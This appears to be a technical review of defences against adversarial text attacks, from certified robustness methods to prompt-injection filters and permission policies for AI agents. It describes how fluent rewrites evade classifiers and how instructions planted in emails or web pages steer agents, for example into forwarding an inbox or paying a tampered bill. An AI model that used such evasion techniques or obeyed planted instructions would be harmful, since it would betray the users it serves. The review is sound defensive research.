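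### What a certificate guarantees

Certified defences don't try to spot an attack. They prove that no change from a given set can alter the classifier's label.

Suppose a message has 20 words and an attacker may replace each one with any of five synonyms. Counting the original word, there are six choices for each position, so the attacker can produce 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, different texts. Checking a million of them per second would take 116 years, so a certificate has to cover them all without checking each one.

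The earliest methods, from 2019, did this through certified training. They draw a box around each word and its synonyms in the space of word vectors, then calculate, layer by layer, the range of scores the network could produce for any input inside the boxes. If the correct label scores highest throughout that range, no combination of those synonyms can change the prediction. Training keeps the ranges narrow. The method only works for fairly small networks, and it doesn't suit models like BERT that split words into pieces.

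Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, used randomised smoothing instead, which works with any classifier:

1. Give every word a pool of up to 100 similar words.
2. Make many random versions of the text by replacing each word with one from its pool.
3. Classify every version, and let g(X, c) be the share that get label c.
4. Use the most common label as the answer for text X.

In the simplest case, a word and its five synonyms share one pool. Swapping one for another then doesn't affect the random versions, so all 3.7 × 10¹⁵ texts get the same answer.

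Usually the pools only overlap. Let q_w be the smallest overlap between the pool of word w and the pool of any of its synonyms. For any text X′ that the attacker can make,

|g(X′, c) − g(X, c)| ≤ 1 − Π q_w

where the product runs over the words that the attacker may change. An attack can lower the winning label's share by this amount and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. The answer is therefore safe if the winner leads by more than 2(1 − Π q_w).

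Say 90% of the random versions of a 20-word message get the label "spam" and 10% get "not spam", a lead of 0.80. If four words have an overlap of 95% and the rest have 100%, the limit is 2(1 − 0.95⁴), or 0.37, and the message has a certificate. If all 20 words have an overlap of 95%, the limit is 1.28 and it doesn't. (The shares come from a random sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.)

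With BERT, SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews, meaning it classified them correctly and could guarantee that no combination of synonyms from its list would change the label. In the same study, TextFooler cut an ordinary BERT model's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. With an older type of network, SAFER certified only 24.92% of Amazon reviews, compared with 14.00% for certified training.

### A reordered sentence is outside the set

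SAFER's guarantee covers texts in which each word of the original is either kept or replaced in place by a listed synonym. For example, moving the second half of "You have won a free prize, call this number today" to the front gives "Call this number today, you have won a free prize". The words and meaning are the same, but every position now has a different word, and none of them is a synonym of the old one. The new message therefore isn't among the 6^n texts that the guarantee covers, where n is the number of words.

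Other certificates drop the synonym list. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) allows an attacker to replace a word with any other word at all. It builds on RanMASK, a method from 2021 that hides most of the words at random, classifies what is left, and repeats this many times. If an attacker has changed d of the n words, and each random version keeps s words visible, then the chance that at least one changed word is visible is

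Δ = 1 − C(n−d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Whenever no changed word is visible, the classifier receives exactly the same input as before and gives the same label. With two labels, the answer is safe if the correct label's share is more than 0.5 + Δ.

For a 20-word message with two words visible at a time, Δ is 0.37 for four changed words and 0.52 for six. Four changes are therefore guaranteed safe if the classifier gets the label right 87% of the time from two words, but six can't be guaranteed safe even with a perfect classifier. Showing one word at a time would raise the limit to nine changes. This kind of certificate can't cover a change to half the words or more, so it can't cover the reordered prize message, which changes all of them.

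A certificate's radius, the number of changed words it tolerates, is small in practice. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calculated certificates for GPT-3.5 that tolerated an average of 1.58 changed words in short film reviews and 3.51 in news items. RanMASK's certificates averaged 1.24 and 2.78 in the same experiment.

CluCERT's figures may also overstate its robustness. A language model first removes the less important words, and the radius applies to the shortened text. But if an attacker changes a word in the full text, the model may keep different words. The proof also assumes that the words filling the hidden positions depend only on the visible words, but CluCERT uses synonyms of the hidden words, which the attacker may have changed.

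### Certificates for insertion and reordering

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first certificates that cover reordering, insertion and deletion as well as synonyms. It treats a text as a list of word vectors plus an order, and uses a different kind of random noise for each type of change, such as a random shuffle for reordering. Its certified accuracy averaged 81.7% against five word-level attacks.

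Zhang and colleagues left out attacks that paraphrase a whole sentence, arguing that these have trouble preserving the meaning. That was reasonable when such attacks followed fixed rules, but a language model can reorder, insert, delete and replace words all at once while preserving the meaning much better.

Newer certificates allow a mix of changes by limiting the edit distance, the total number of insertions, deletions and replacements. *CERT-ED* (2024) covers attacks that insert words, such as CLARE and one mode of BAE. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improved on it. The method makes many copies of a text, deletes most of the words in each at random, and classifies what remains. Random deletions also protect against insertions and replacements, because two texts that share a long sequence of words will often shrink to the same few words. Long texts can lose a larger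 share of their words and still be easy to classify, so the deletion rate rises with length.

The table shows how many edits the certificates tolerated on average, with a minimum deletion rate of 90% or 95%.

| Texts | Average length in words | Edits tolerated (90%) | Accuracy (90%) | Edits tolerated (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 134 | 0.99 | 57.0% | 1.41 |
| IMDB reviews | 231 | 2.86 | 88.0% | 4.26 |
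| Spam and ordinary emails | 228 | 6.25 | 97.7% | 11.58 |
| Reliable and unreliable news | 270 | 5.65 | 97.9% | 9.64 |

Moving "call this number today" to the front of the prize message takes eight edits, because each of the four words has to be deleted and reinserted. Doing this to one sentence of an email would therefore exceed the average allowance at the 90% rate.

Bethany and colleagues' rewrites change much more of the text. On average, they are 70 to 86 edits, apparently counted in characters, away from the original claims, which are only 103 characters long.

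For a typical email at the 90% rate, the certified set still contains at least 10³⁸ texts. Nearly all of them are nonsense, since the attacker may insert any word anywhere. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning. A set defined by edit distance leaves out harmless rewordings and can include changes that reverse the meaning. If a classifier labels "The film was good" positive and has a certificate for one edit, it will also label "The film was bad" positive.

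Smoothed classifiers often resist attacks better than their certificates guarantee, so they may still classify a text outside the certified set correctly. With up to 3,000 queries per text, TextFooler cut the accuracy of AdaptDel's email classifier only from 96% to 94%, while that of a classifier with adversarial training fell from 97% to 51%. But all five attacks in that test change individual words or characters, so it remains unclear how well smoothing would resist a full rewrite.

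Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. AdaptDel classifies 5,000 versions of every text. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) looks for certificates that need less computation, and compares its method with smoothing at about 2,000 runs per text. Its certificate for text covers only a limited number of insertions, so it doesn't solve the problem of rewrites. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) avoids random sampling, but Huang and colleagues point out that it only works for convolutional networks and gives much smaller guarantees.

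### Asking a language model to spot the attack

One defence is to ask a language model whether someone has tampered with a message. Sultana and colleagues tried this with a simple yes-or-no question. The model caught every planted fake answer and raised no false alarms. But it missed 92% to 100% of the Deceptor texts, and in that test it wrongly flagged up to 31.6% of the clean texts.

The table shows the share of texts that the detector flagged as adversarial, for Dynamic Deceptor.

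| Texts | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, rewritten | Llama-3-70B, clean | Llama-3-70B, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 7.8% | 0% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Other spam | 5.9% | 0% | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| Hate speech | 20.9% | 1.1% | 26.1% | 1.1% |
| Toxic comments | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.7% | 0% |
| False political claims | 12.0% | 0% | 24.6% | 1.4% |

The detector flagged clean texts more often than rewritten ones in every row, so reversing its answers would have improved it. The percentages suggest that the clean texts were the original versions of the rewritten ones. If so, the detector was probably reacting to crude or dishonest content that the rewriting had toned down, and its false alarm rate for ordinary, harmless messages is unknown.

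The wording of the question matters too. Sultana and colleagues first used an existing prompt that asks whether a particular AI safety researcher would allow the text to reach a superintelligent chatbot. It caught every planted answer and flagged no clean film reviews, but it also flagged 92% of clean spam text messages and 86% of clean toxic comments.

A better prompt or a newer model might help, but fluent rewrites are inherently harder to detect than planted answers, which are visible in the text. A fluent rewrite of a spam message looks like any other message. It is adversarial only because of its relation to an original that the detector doesn't have and to a classifier that mislabels it.

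### Paraphrasing the input

If an attack depends on exact wording, rewording the text before classifying it should break the attack. Sultana and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase each successful Deceptor text and gave the result to the target model. The table shows how often the target labelled the paraphrases correctly.

| Texts | GPT-4o, Dynamic | GPT-4o, Static | Llama-3-70B, Dynamic | Llama-3-70B, Static |
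|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 21.6% | 40.0% | 16.4% | 21.1% |
| Other spam | 25.2% | 27.0% | 18.7% | 14.3% |
| Hate speech | 2.2% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | 1.4% | 7.9% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| False political claims | 10.0% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0% |

The 40% figure looks encouraging but seems to come from just 25 texts.

Paraphrasing worked better as a defence against spam than against hate speech because a paraphrased spam message still has to mention the prize or the number to call. The new wording may also be easier to recognise as spam. With hate speech, safety training makes language models less likely to write hateful text, so a paraphrase tends to remove whatever hostility the attack had left, which makes the message even harder to detect.

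The same thing could happen to texts that nobody has attacked. A filter that catches a hateful tweet might miss a polite paraphrase of it. Sultana and colleagues don't report how paraphrasing affected unaltered texts, but in the lie-detector experiment a plain paraphrase made about a third of the lies pass as truth.

Deceptor often softens the original, so some of the texts that the defence failed to correct may no longer have been harmful. This could make the defence look worse than it is, but it probably still doesn't work well. The figure for GPT-4o and Static Deceptor on hate speech corresponds to 3 corrections out of 85 texts. The defence would have corrected half of the texts that were still hateful only if there were just 6 of them. The same caveat applies to the other two defences, because a filter does no harm by letting a harmless message through.

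Bethany and colleagues had more success with simplifying claims, which targets a known habit of the rewrites instead of just changing the wording.

### Cleaning the input

Other defences try to restore the text as it was before the attack. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes an early version that hides some of the words and has a masked language model fill the gaps. The survey reports that this improved accuracy under TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which all change words or characters. A newer defence, DiffuseDef, adds random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the classifier, removes the noise in several steps, and averages the results.

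*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a formula that helps explain why this approach suits such attacks. Suppose the defence first damages the input at random, producing z. An ideal cleaner then picks the clean text x₀ according to

p(x₀ | z) ∝ p(x₀) · p(z | x₀)

The first factor, p(x₀), is how common such a text is in general, and the second is how well it fits what is left of the input. The cleaner replaces an odd word or a string of gibberish with more common wording because it makes p(x₀) low, but it is unlikely to change a fluent rewrite, whose p(x₀) is already high.

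The formula suggests another reason why cleaning could fail on hate speech. If harmful texts are rare in the cleaner's training data, it may restore a damaged one as something more benign. This is useful for a chatbot, because a harmless request is safe to answer, but a hate speech filter needs the hostile words to recognise the text as hate speech.

More recent cleaners use a language model that reasons about the text. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) has one look for signs of tampering, correct them and explain each correction. The paper reports large falls in attack success on both short and long texts. In its examples, the model restores "gurl" to "girl" and "gaol" to "goal", though the explanation wrongly says that "gaol" sounds like "goal". (It sounds like "jail".)

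In another example, the cleaner treats the word "hate" in a text's last sentence as an attacker's substitution meant to reverse the sentiment. There is some evidence for this, because the word clashes with the rest of the text. But people do end friendly reviews with a complaint, and if the author really wrote "hate", the cleaner has changed the opinion they expressed. When a language model has rewritten the whole message, there may be no such clash.

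## What would a defence that uses context look like?

A filter meant to detect fluent rewrites has no original message to compare them with. A filter that protects an AI agent has an advantage because it can compare each document with the user's request. Most filters for agents, including PIGuard and ProtectAI's detector, classify the document by its text alone. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents a filter that uses both the request and the rest of the document.

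### Measuring what a sentence adds

The filter decides which sentences to delete before the agent reads a document. It uses an encoder, φ, that turns any text into a list of 1,024 numbers. Let q be the user's request, s the document, sⱼ one of its sentences, and s₋ⱼ the document without that sentence. For each sentence, the filter takes five steps:

1. Encode the sentence alone.
2. Encode the request followed by the whole document.
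3. Encode the request followed by the document without the sentence.
4. Subtract, to find how much the sentence changes the numbers.
5. Join this difference to the sentence's own numbers, and give all 2,048 to a small classifier.

The classifier's input is therefore

xⱼ = φ(sⱼ) ‖ [ φ(q; s) − φ(q; s₋ⱼ) ]

where ‖ means putting one list after the other. The classifier returns the probability that the sentence is malicious, and the filter deletes the sentence if this is above 0.5.

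Take the sentence "Log in before you continue." On a shop's checkout page it is probably a genuine step. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, give a similar login prompt as an example of a helpful instruction that an agent should follow. In a customer's review of a kettle, it would be suspicious. Suppose the encoder produced only two numbers, one for how much a text is about products and one for how much it is about accounts:

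| | Request to buy a kettle, checkout page | Request to summarize reviews, review page |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.10, 0.90) |
| Request and page, with the sentence | (0.70, 0.50) | (0.80, 0.25) |
| Request and page, without it | (0.72, 0.45) | (0.90, 0.05) |
| Difference | (−0.02, 0.05) | (−0.10, 0.20) |

These numbers are invented, and a real encoder's numbers don't have such clear meanings. A filter that used only the sentence would get the same input both times. Including the difference makes the inputs distinct, because the sentence changes the review page much more than it changes a checkout page that already mentions accounts.

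The difference measures how unexpected a sentence is, not whether the user would want the agent to act on it. Context-aware attacks are designed to make the planted text look expected. A false service charge might barely change the numbers for a bill that already lists several charges.

The training data has a related weakness. Liu and colleagues had a language model write documents, user requests and malicious goals, based on examples from the bank, chat and travel settings of AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agent tasks. A program inserted each malicious goal at a random point in a document and paired the result with every request. Inserted sentences are labelled malicious and original ones harmless, whatever the request, so the classifier gets no examples of a sentence that is harmless under one request and malicious under another, like the login prompt.

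Only the filter's small classifier needs training, and the agent took about as long with the filter as without it. DataFilter, which relies on a full language model, made the agent two to three times slower.

### Results against an adaptive attacker

Liu and colleagues tested the filter with AutoDojo, which rewrites injections using feedback from the defended agent. The table shows how many tasks a GPT-4o-mini agent completed when not under attack, and how often AutoDojo's attacks succeeded.

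| Defence | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDojo, attacks that succeed | AgentDyn, tasks completed | AgentDyn, attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| DataFilter | 64.2% | 33.8% | 40.0% | 31.8% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Context-aware detection | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |

(Each figure is an average over a benchmark's three settings, so some differ slightly from those that Ma and colleagues calculated over all cases.)

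Context-aware detection was the best of these filters at stopping attacks, but it lowered the task completion rate by 8 to 10 percentage points. Its best result was in the bank setting, where AutoDojo's disguised payment instructions succeeded against PIGuard in more than half of cases but against context-aware detection in 5.6%. The agent also completed as many tasks there as it did with no defence. This suggests the filter can catch some well-disguised text, at least in a setting its training data imitates.

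AgentDyn is a better test of how well the filter works on unfamiliar material, because none of the training examples came from it. Attacks rarely succeeded there either, but while under attack the agent completed 18.5% of its tasks with the filter, compared with 30.3% without it.

The researchers are not independent of the tests, because Ma and Vorobeychik also helped to create AutoDojo, and Vorobeychik helped to create AgentDyn. The researchers didn't train the filter on AutoDojo's attacks, but testing it against another group's attack would be a useful check.

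### How much the context contributes

Liu and colleagues also tested versions of the filter that lacked the user's request or the surrounding text. On AgentDyn, the results were:

| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 36.7% | 18.5% | 8.6% |
| Without the request | 28.3% | 12.9% | 7.5% |
| Without the surrounding text | 16.7% | 11.1% | 4.9% |

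The versions with less context look safer, but only because they delete so much that the agent can't do its job.

Context hardly mattered on AgentDojo. The three versions of the filter were within 6.6 points of each other on every measure, and the agent completed slightly more tasks with the version that didn't see the surrounding text than with the full filter. Perhaps the malicious goals there are so similar to those in the training data that the filter can recognise them from the sentence alone.

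The drop from 36.7% to 16.7% is the main evidence that context helps, but it is less solid than it looks. AgentDyn has 60 tasks, so the drop is from 22 tasks to 10. The 36.7% figure also looks unusually high. When Liu and colleagues lowered the full filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, the filter deleted more and the agent completed 18.3% of tasks (averaging the three settings), which makes sense. But when they raised the threshold to 0.75, the filter deleted less and the agent completed only 23.3%, when it should have completed at least as many tasks as it did at 0.5.

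Liu and colleagues report that 36.7% is an average over four training runs, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. But the figures for the benchmark's three settings each correspond to a whole number of tasks, as do the three for AgentDojo. Averages of four runs would rarely all be whole numbers, so the headline results may come from a single run.

The version without the surrounding text can't measure what a sentence adds to a document, so it encodes the request and the sentence together instead. Some of the drop may come from this change in the calculation rather than from the missing context. Context probably helps on AgentDyn, but it's hard to say by how much.

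### Two kinds of adversarial training

To make the filter harder to evade, Liu and colleagues gave it further training on attacked examples. The training minimises

L = α · L_adv + (1 − α) · L_orig

where L_orig is the classifier's error on the original examples, L_adv is its error on the attacked ones, and α is the weight on the attacked ones. They made the attacked examples in two ways.

One method changes the classifier's input numbers directly. For a malicious sentence with input x, it looks for the change δ that makes the classifier g most wrong:

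maximize L(g(x + δ), malicious) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every number i

It approximates the answer by making a small random change, taking one step along the gradient, and trimming any change larger than a limit ε, which is a quarter of the numbers' average size. The result may not correspond to any sentence. This would be a serious problem for an attacker, who has to submit real text, but a defender only needs difficult training examples.

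The other method uses real text. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rewrites each malicious instruction three times in each of seven styles, with the document as context. It gets no feedback from the filter, so its rewrites are probably much easier to catch than AutoDojo's. The table shows the results of training on DeepSeek's rewrites.

| Weight on attacked examples (α) | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDojo, attacks that succeed | AgentDyn, tasks completed | AgentDyn, attacks that succeed |
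|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no further training) | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.001 | 58.8% | 8.1% | 27.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.005 | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Changing the numbers directly gave similar results up to a weight of 0.01. At a weight of 0.05, the results were less extreme, with 44.0% of tasks completed and 2.1% of attacks succeeding on AgentDojo.

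The paper's summary is more favourable than these figures. It says that adversarial training can bring attack success on AgentDojo below 10% with almost no loss of useful work, but attack success with the filter was already 8.0% without that training. It also says that reaching 0% causes only a modest loss, but that loss is 16 points of completed tasks, on top of the 8 already lost with the filter.

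On AgentDyn, even the lightest training seems to have raised attack success and reduced the number of completed tasks. The rise in attack success from 8.6% to 10.4% could be chance, since the margins of error across training runs are 1.6 and 1.0 points. The fall in completed tasks is much larger than the published margins, though the starting figure of 36.7% is doubtful.

It would be surprising if a weight of 0.001 on attacked examples caused such a fall. Every adversarially trained version was trained for three extra passes through the data, while the version with a weight of zero had no extra passes, so the extra training may have caused it. Liu and colleagues could test this by running the extra passes without attacked examples.

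Heavier training works in some settings. At a weight of 0.05, no attacks succeeded in the banking setting and the agent completed the same share of tasks as before. But in the travel setting, the same training cut the share of tasks completed from 50% to 12%. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the weight separately for each use, so whoever installs the filter needs their own realistic test tasks.

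### Simplifying the input

Bethany and colleagues designed a defence to undo the long, formal, hedged style of their own rewrites. Before a claim reaches the fact-checker, GPT-4o rewrites it in simple, direct language and removes ambiguous qualifiers, with instructions to keep the exact meaning.

| Fact-checker | Attack success before | Attack success after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30.35% | 10.57% | 65% |
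| Verifact | 40.34% | 20.77% | 49% |
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 10.43% | 48% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 58.28% | 40% |

Simplification recovered about half of the reading ease that the claims had lost. It helped least with ClaimBuster, whose word matching can fail on any rewording, however simple.

Some of the improvement may come from chance rather than simpler language. The attack keeps the first attempt that works, so if a fact-checker's answers vary from run to run, some attempts succeeded by luck and might fail if submitted again. Resubmitting the successful rewrites unchanged would show how many of them depended on luck.

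The simplifier could also distort honest claims. For example, changing "the policy may have raised prices" to "the policy raised prices" makes the claim stronger and possibly false. The results cover only attacked claims, so they don't show how often this happens.

The attacker also wrote the rewrites before the simplifier was in place. An attacker who could submit claims to the defended fact-checker could learn which changes survive simplification. The simplifier removes hedges and long words fairly predictably, so the attacker could rely on other changes, such as describing the same event differently but just as simply.

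### Signals outside the text

A spammer can use a language model to reword a message, but can't change when the sending account was opened. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested how well account information identifies bots among 2,432 Twitter accounts. One classifier used 24 features of the account, such as its age, number of followers and the digits in its name. Another used 12 features of the text in the profile and one tweet, such as its length and the number of links.

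A program then made the bots' tweets look more human by removing excess links, hashtags and mentions and reducing the use of capital letters and repeated punctuation. The text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the account classifier's stayed at 0.981.

The account classifier's performance was bound to stay stable because none of its features depend on the tweet. Its strong performance without the text is more informative. Adding the text features raised its AUC only to 0.984.

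The test is weaker evidence about language models, because none was used for the rewriting and the text classifier only counted surface features. A classifier that takes account of what the words mean might have done better. To simulate a perfect rewrite, Katyal also replaced the text features with values typical of human accounts. The text classifier's AUC then fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing.

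The data also dates from 2017 and 2018, when 46% of the human accounts and 1% of the bots had a verified badge. Anyone has been able to buy a badge since late 2022, but removing the badge and the other profile features lowered the AUC by only 0.001. A bigger problem, which Katyal acknowledges, is that bot operators can buy or steal old accounts with a believable history.

Account history is also evidence about the sender rather than the message, so it helps to identify a bot that sends spam, but not a real person who has a language model disguise a hateful message. When an agent reads a document, the nearest equivalent to account history is who wrote each passage. A login prompt from the shop deserves more trust than the same words in a customer's review.

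### Limiting what the agent may do

Another approach is to let the agent read anything but restrict its actions. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, do this with a list of the tools that the agent may use and the values it may give them. Their main example is a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. From the request, a language model writes a policy that allows the agent only to search for that email.
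2. Alice's email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack. The language model proposes letting the agent read email and post to Slack. A program that checks logical rules finds that this would allow more than before, so the change needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the language model proposes allowing posts to that name only. This allows less than before, so it takes effect automatically.
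4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the language model falls for it and proposes allowing this, the approver can refuse.

In their own tests on AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

The approver may have to recognise an injection, even though Progent itself doesn't. In the example, Alice's email and the planted instruction each lead to a request for more permissions, and someone has to work out which request the user wanted. A system that automatically approves every request loses the protection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that Progent controls only the agent's use of tools, so it doesn't prevent an attack that makes the agent write a false summary.

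*DRIFT* (2025) describes a system with three parts. A planner works out from the request which tools the agent should use, in what order and with what values. A validator, also a language model, judges whether a departure from the plan is acceptable. An isolator deletes from the agent's memory any instructions that conflict with the request, so DRIFT relies partly on detection.

Liu and colleagues compared their filter with both systems on three agents. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed when not under attack, then the percentage of AutoDojo's attacks that succeeded.

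| Benchmark and agent | No defence | Context-aware detection | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 65.8 / 52.5 | 57.6 / 8.0 | 62.0 / 7.8 | 49.1 / 6.1 |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.6 / 33.3 | 51.6 / 10.5 | 56.8 / 3.6 | 67.2 / 8.7 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-235B | 82.3 / 70.7 | 62.0 / 16.1 | 73.2 / 11.4 | 86.4 / 16.3 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 46.7 / 35.1 | 36.7 / 8.6 | 6.7 / 8.2 | 18.3 / 9.9 |
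| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.0 / 24.2 | 21.7 / 10.0 | 1.7 / 8.5 | 18.3 / 5.5 |
| AgentDyn, Qwen3-235B | 65.0 / 46.0 | 31.7 / 23.4 | 10.0 / 34.9 | 31.7 / 26.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their filter consistently beats the alternatives on usefulness, security or both, but this overstates its results on AgentDojo. With Gemini, DRIFT completed more tasks than the filter and stopped more of AutoDojo's attacks. With all three agents, Progent completed more tasks than the filter and had lower attack success rates, by margins that ranged from slight to large.

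On AgentDyn, Progent blocks nearly all useful work, and DRIFT usually completes fewer tasks than the filter. Li and colleagues, who designed AgentDyn, explain that AgentDojo suits defences that follow a plan. If the user asks an agent to pay a bill, the planner can predict that the agent will open a file and then send money. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, whereas all 60 of AgentDyn's do. Each AgentDyn task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, which the agent has to follow. The agent has about 33 tools, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, which makes it harder for Progent to write a suitable policy.

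The same thing happens with vague requests. Ma and colleagues found that Progent and DRIFT resist attacks well when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, because they often allow only tools that read information. This stops the agent from sending money to an attacker, but also from paying a bill that is really on the list.

Restricting which tools an agent can use doesn't help much if the attacker only wants to change a value. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested 90 cases in which the attacker tampers with the user's own task. With this kind of defence, 15.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 17.0% without a defence, because the agent was using the expected tools with the wrong values.

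Some newer systems track where each value came from. One of them, ROPE, allows a sensitive value, such as a payee's account number, only if it traces back to the user. Ma and colleagues found that this lowered the task completion rate on AgentDojo by at most 7 percentage points. But when a user says "pay whatever the bill says", the amount has to come from the bill, and tracing it there doesn't show whether someone has tampered with it.

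### What a defence would need

These results suggest four requirements.

A defence needs a statement of the task that the attacker can't edit. The user's request is the obvious choice, but a vague request leaves most decisions to documents that an attacker may have altered. *Beyond Instruction Override* defines an injection as planted content that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to make. On this view, the statement should specify which source decides what, for example that the amount of a payment comes from the bill but the account comes from the user's saved contacts. Chang and colleagues add that a defence should consider the system's rules about whom to trust, the tools it has, and what it remembers from earlier. A spam filter has no user request, so it has to rely more on facts about the sender.

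The defence then has to compare each passage with that statement. Context-aware detection compares each sentence with the request and the document together, so an attacker who can write several passages can influence what the sentence is compared with. *MINE* (2026) tested a similar filter, which checks whether each passage is relevant, against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. The attacker planted two on-topic passages at opposite ends of a document and succeeded 4.76% of the time on short documents and 23.20% on longer ones. Checking for relevance also isn't enough because a false account number is still relevant to a bill.

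Training needs realistic rewrites with correct labels. Liu and colleagues told the language model to preserve each attack's goal, but they don't report checking that an agent would still follow the rewritten instructions. Biswas's experiment suggests that many disguised injections stop working. If so, labelling them all as malicious would teach a filter to delete harmless text, which may be one reason adversarial training reduced useful work so much. Hate speech classifiers have the same problem when rewrites remove the hostility. The training data should also include harmless instructions and sentences whose label depends on the request.

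Finally, the tests need an attacker who adapts to the defence and a measure of how much useful work the agent still does. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) built most of its test pages from injections found on real websites. When a program revised failed injections using feedback from the agent, the injections succeeded 78.79% of the time on average. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but still followed it while working on a task, so testing a detector on its own can be misleading. The most accurate model prompted to detect injections raised false alarms on 14% to 15% of harmless pages. If those errors were independent, an agent that read ten harmless pages would hit at least one false alarm about four times in five.
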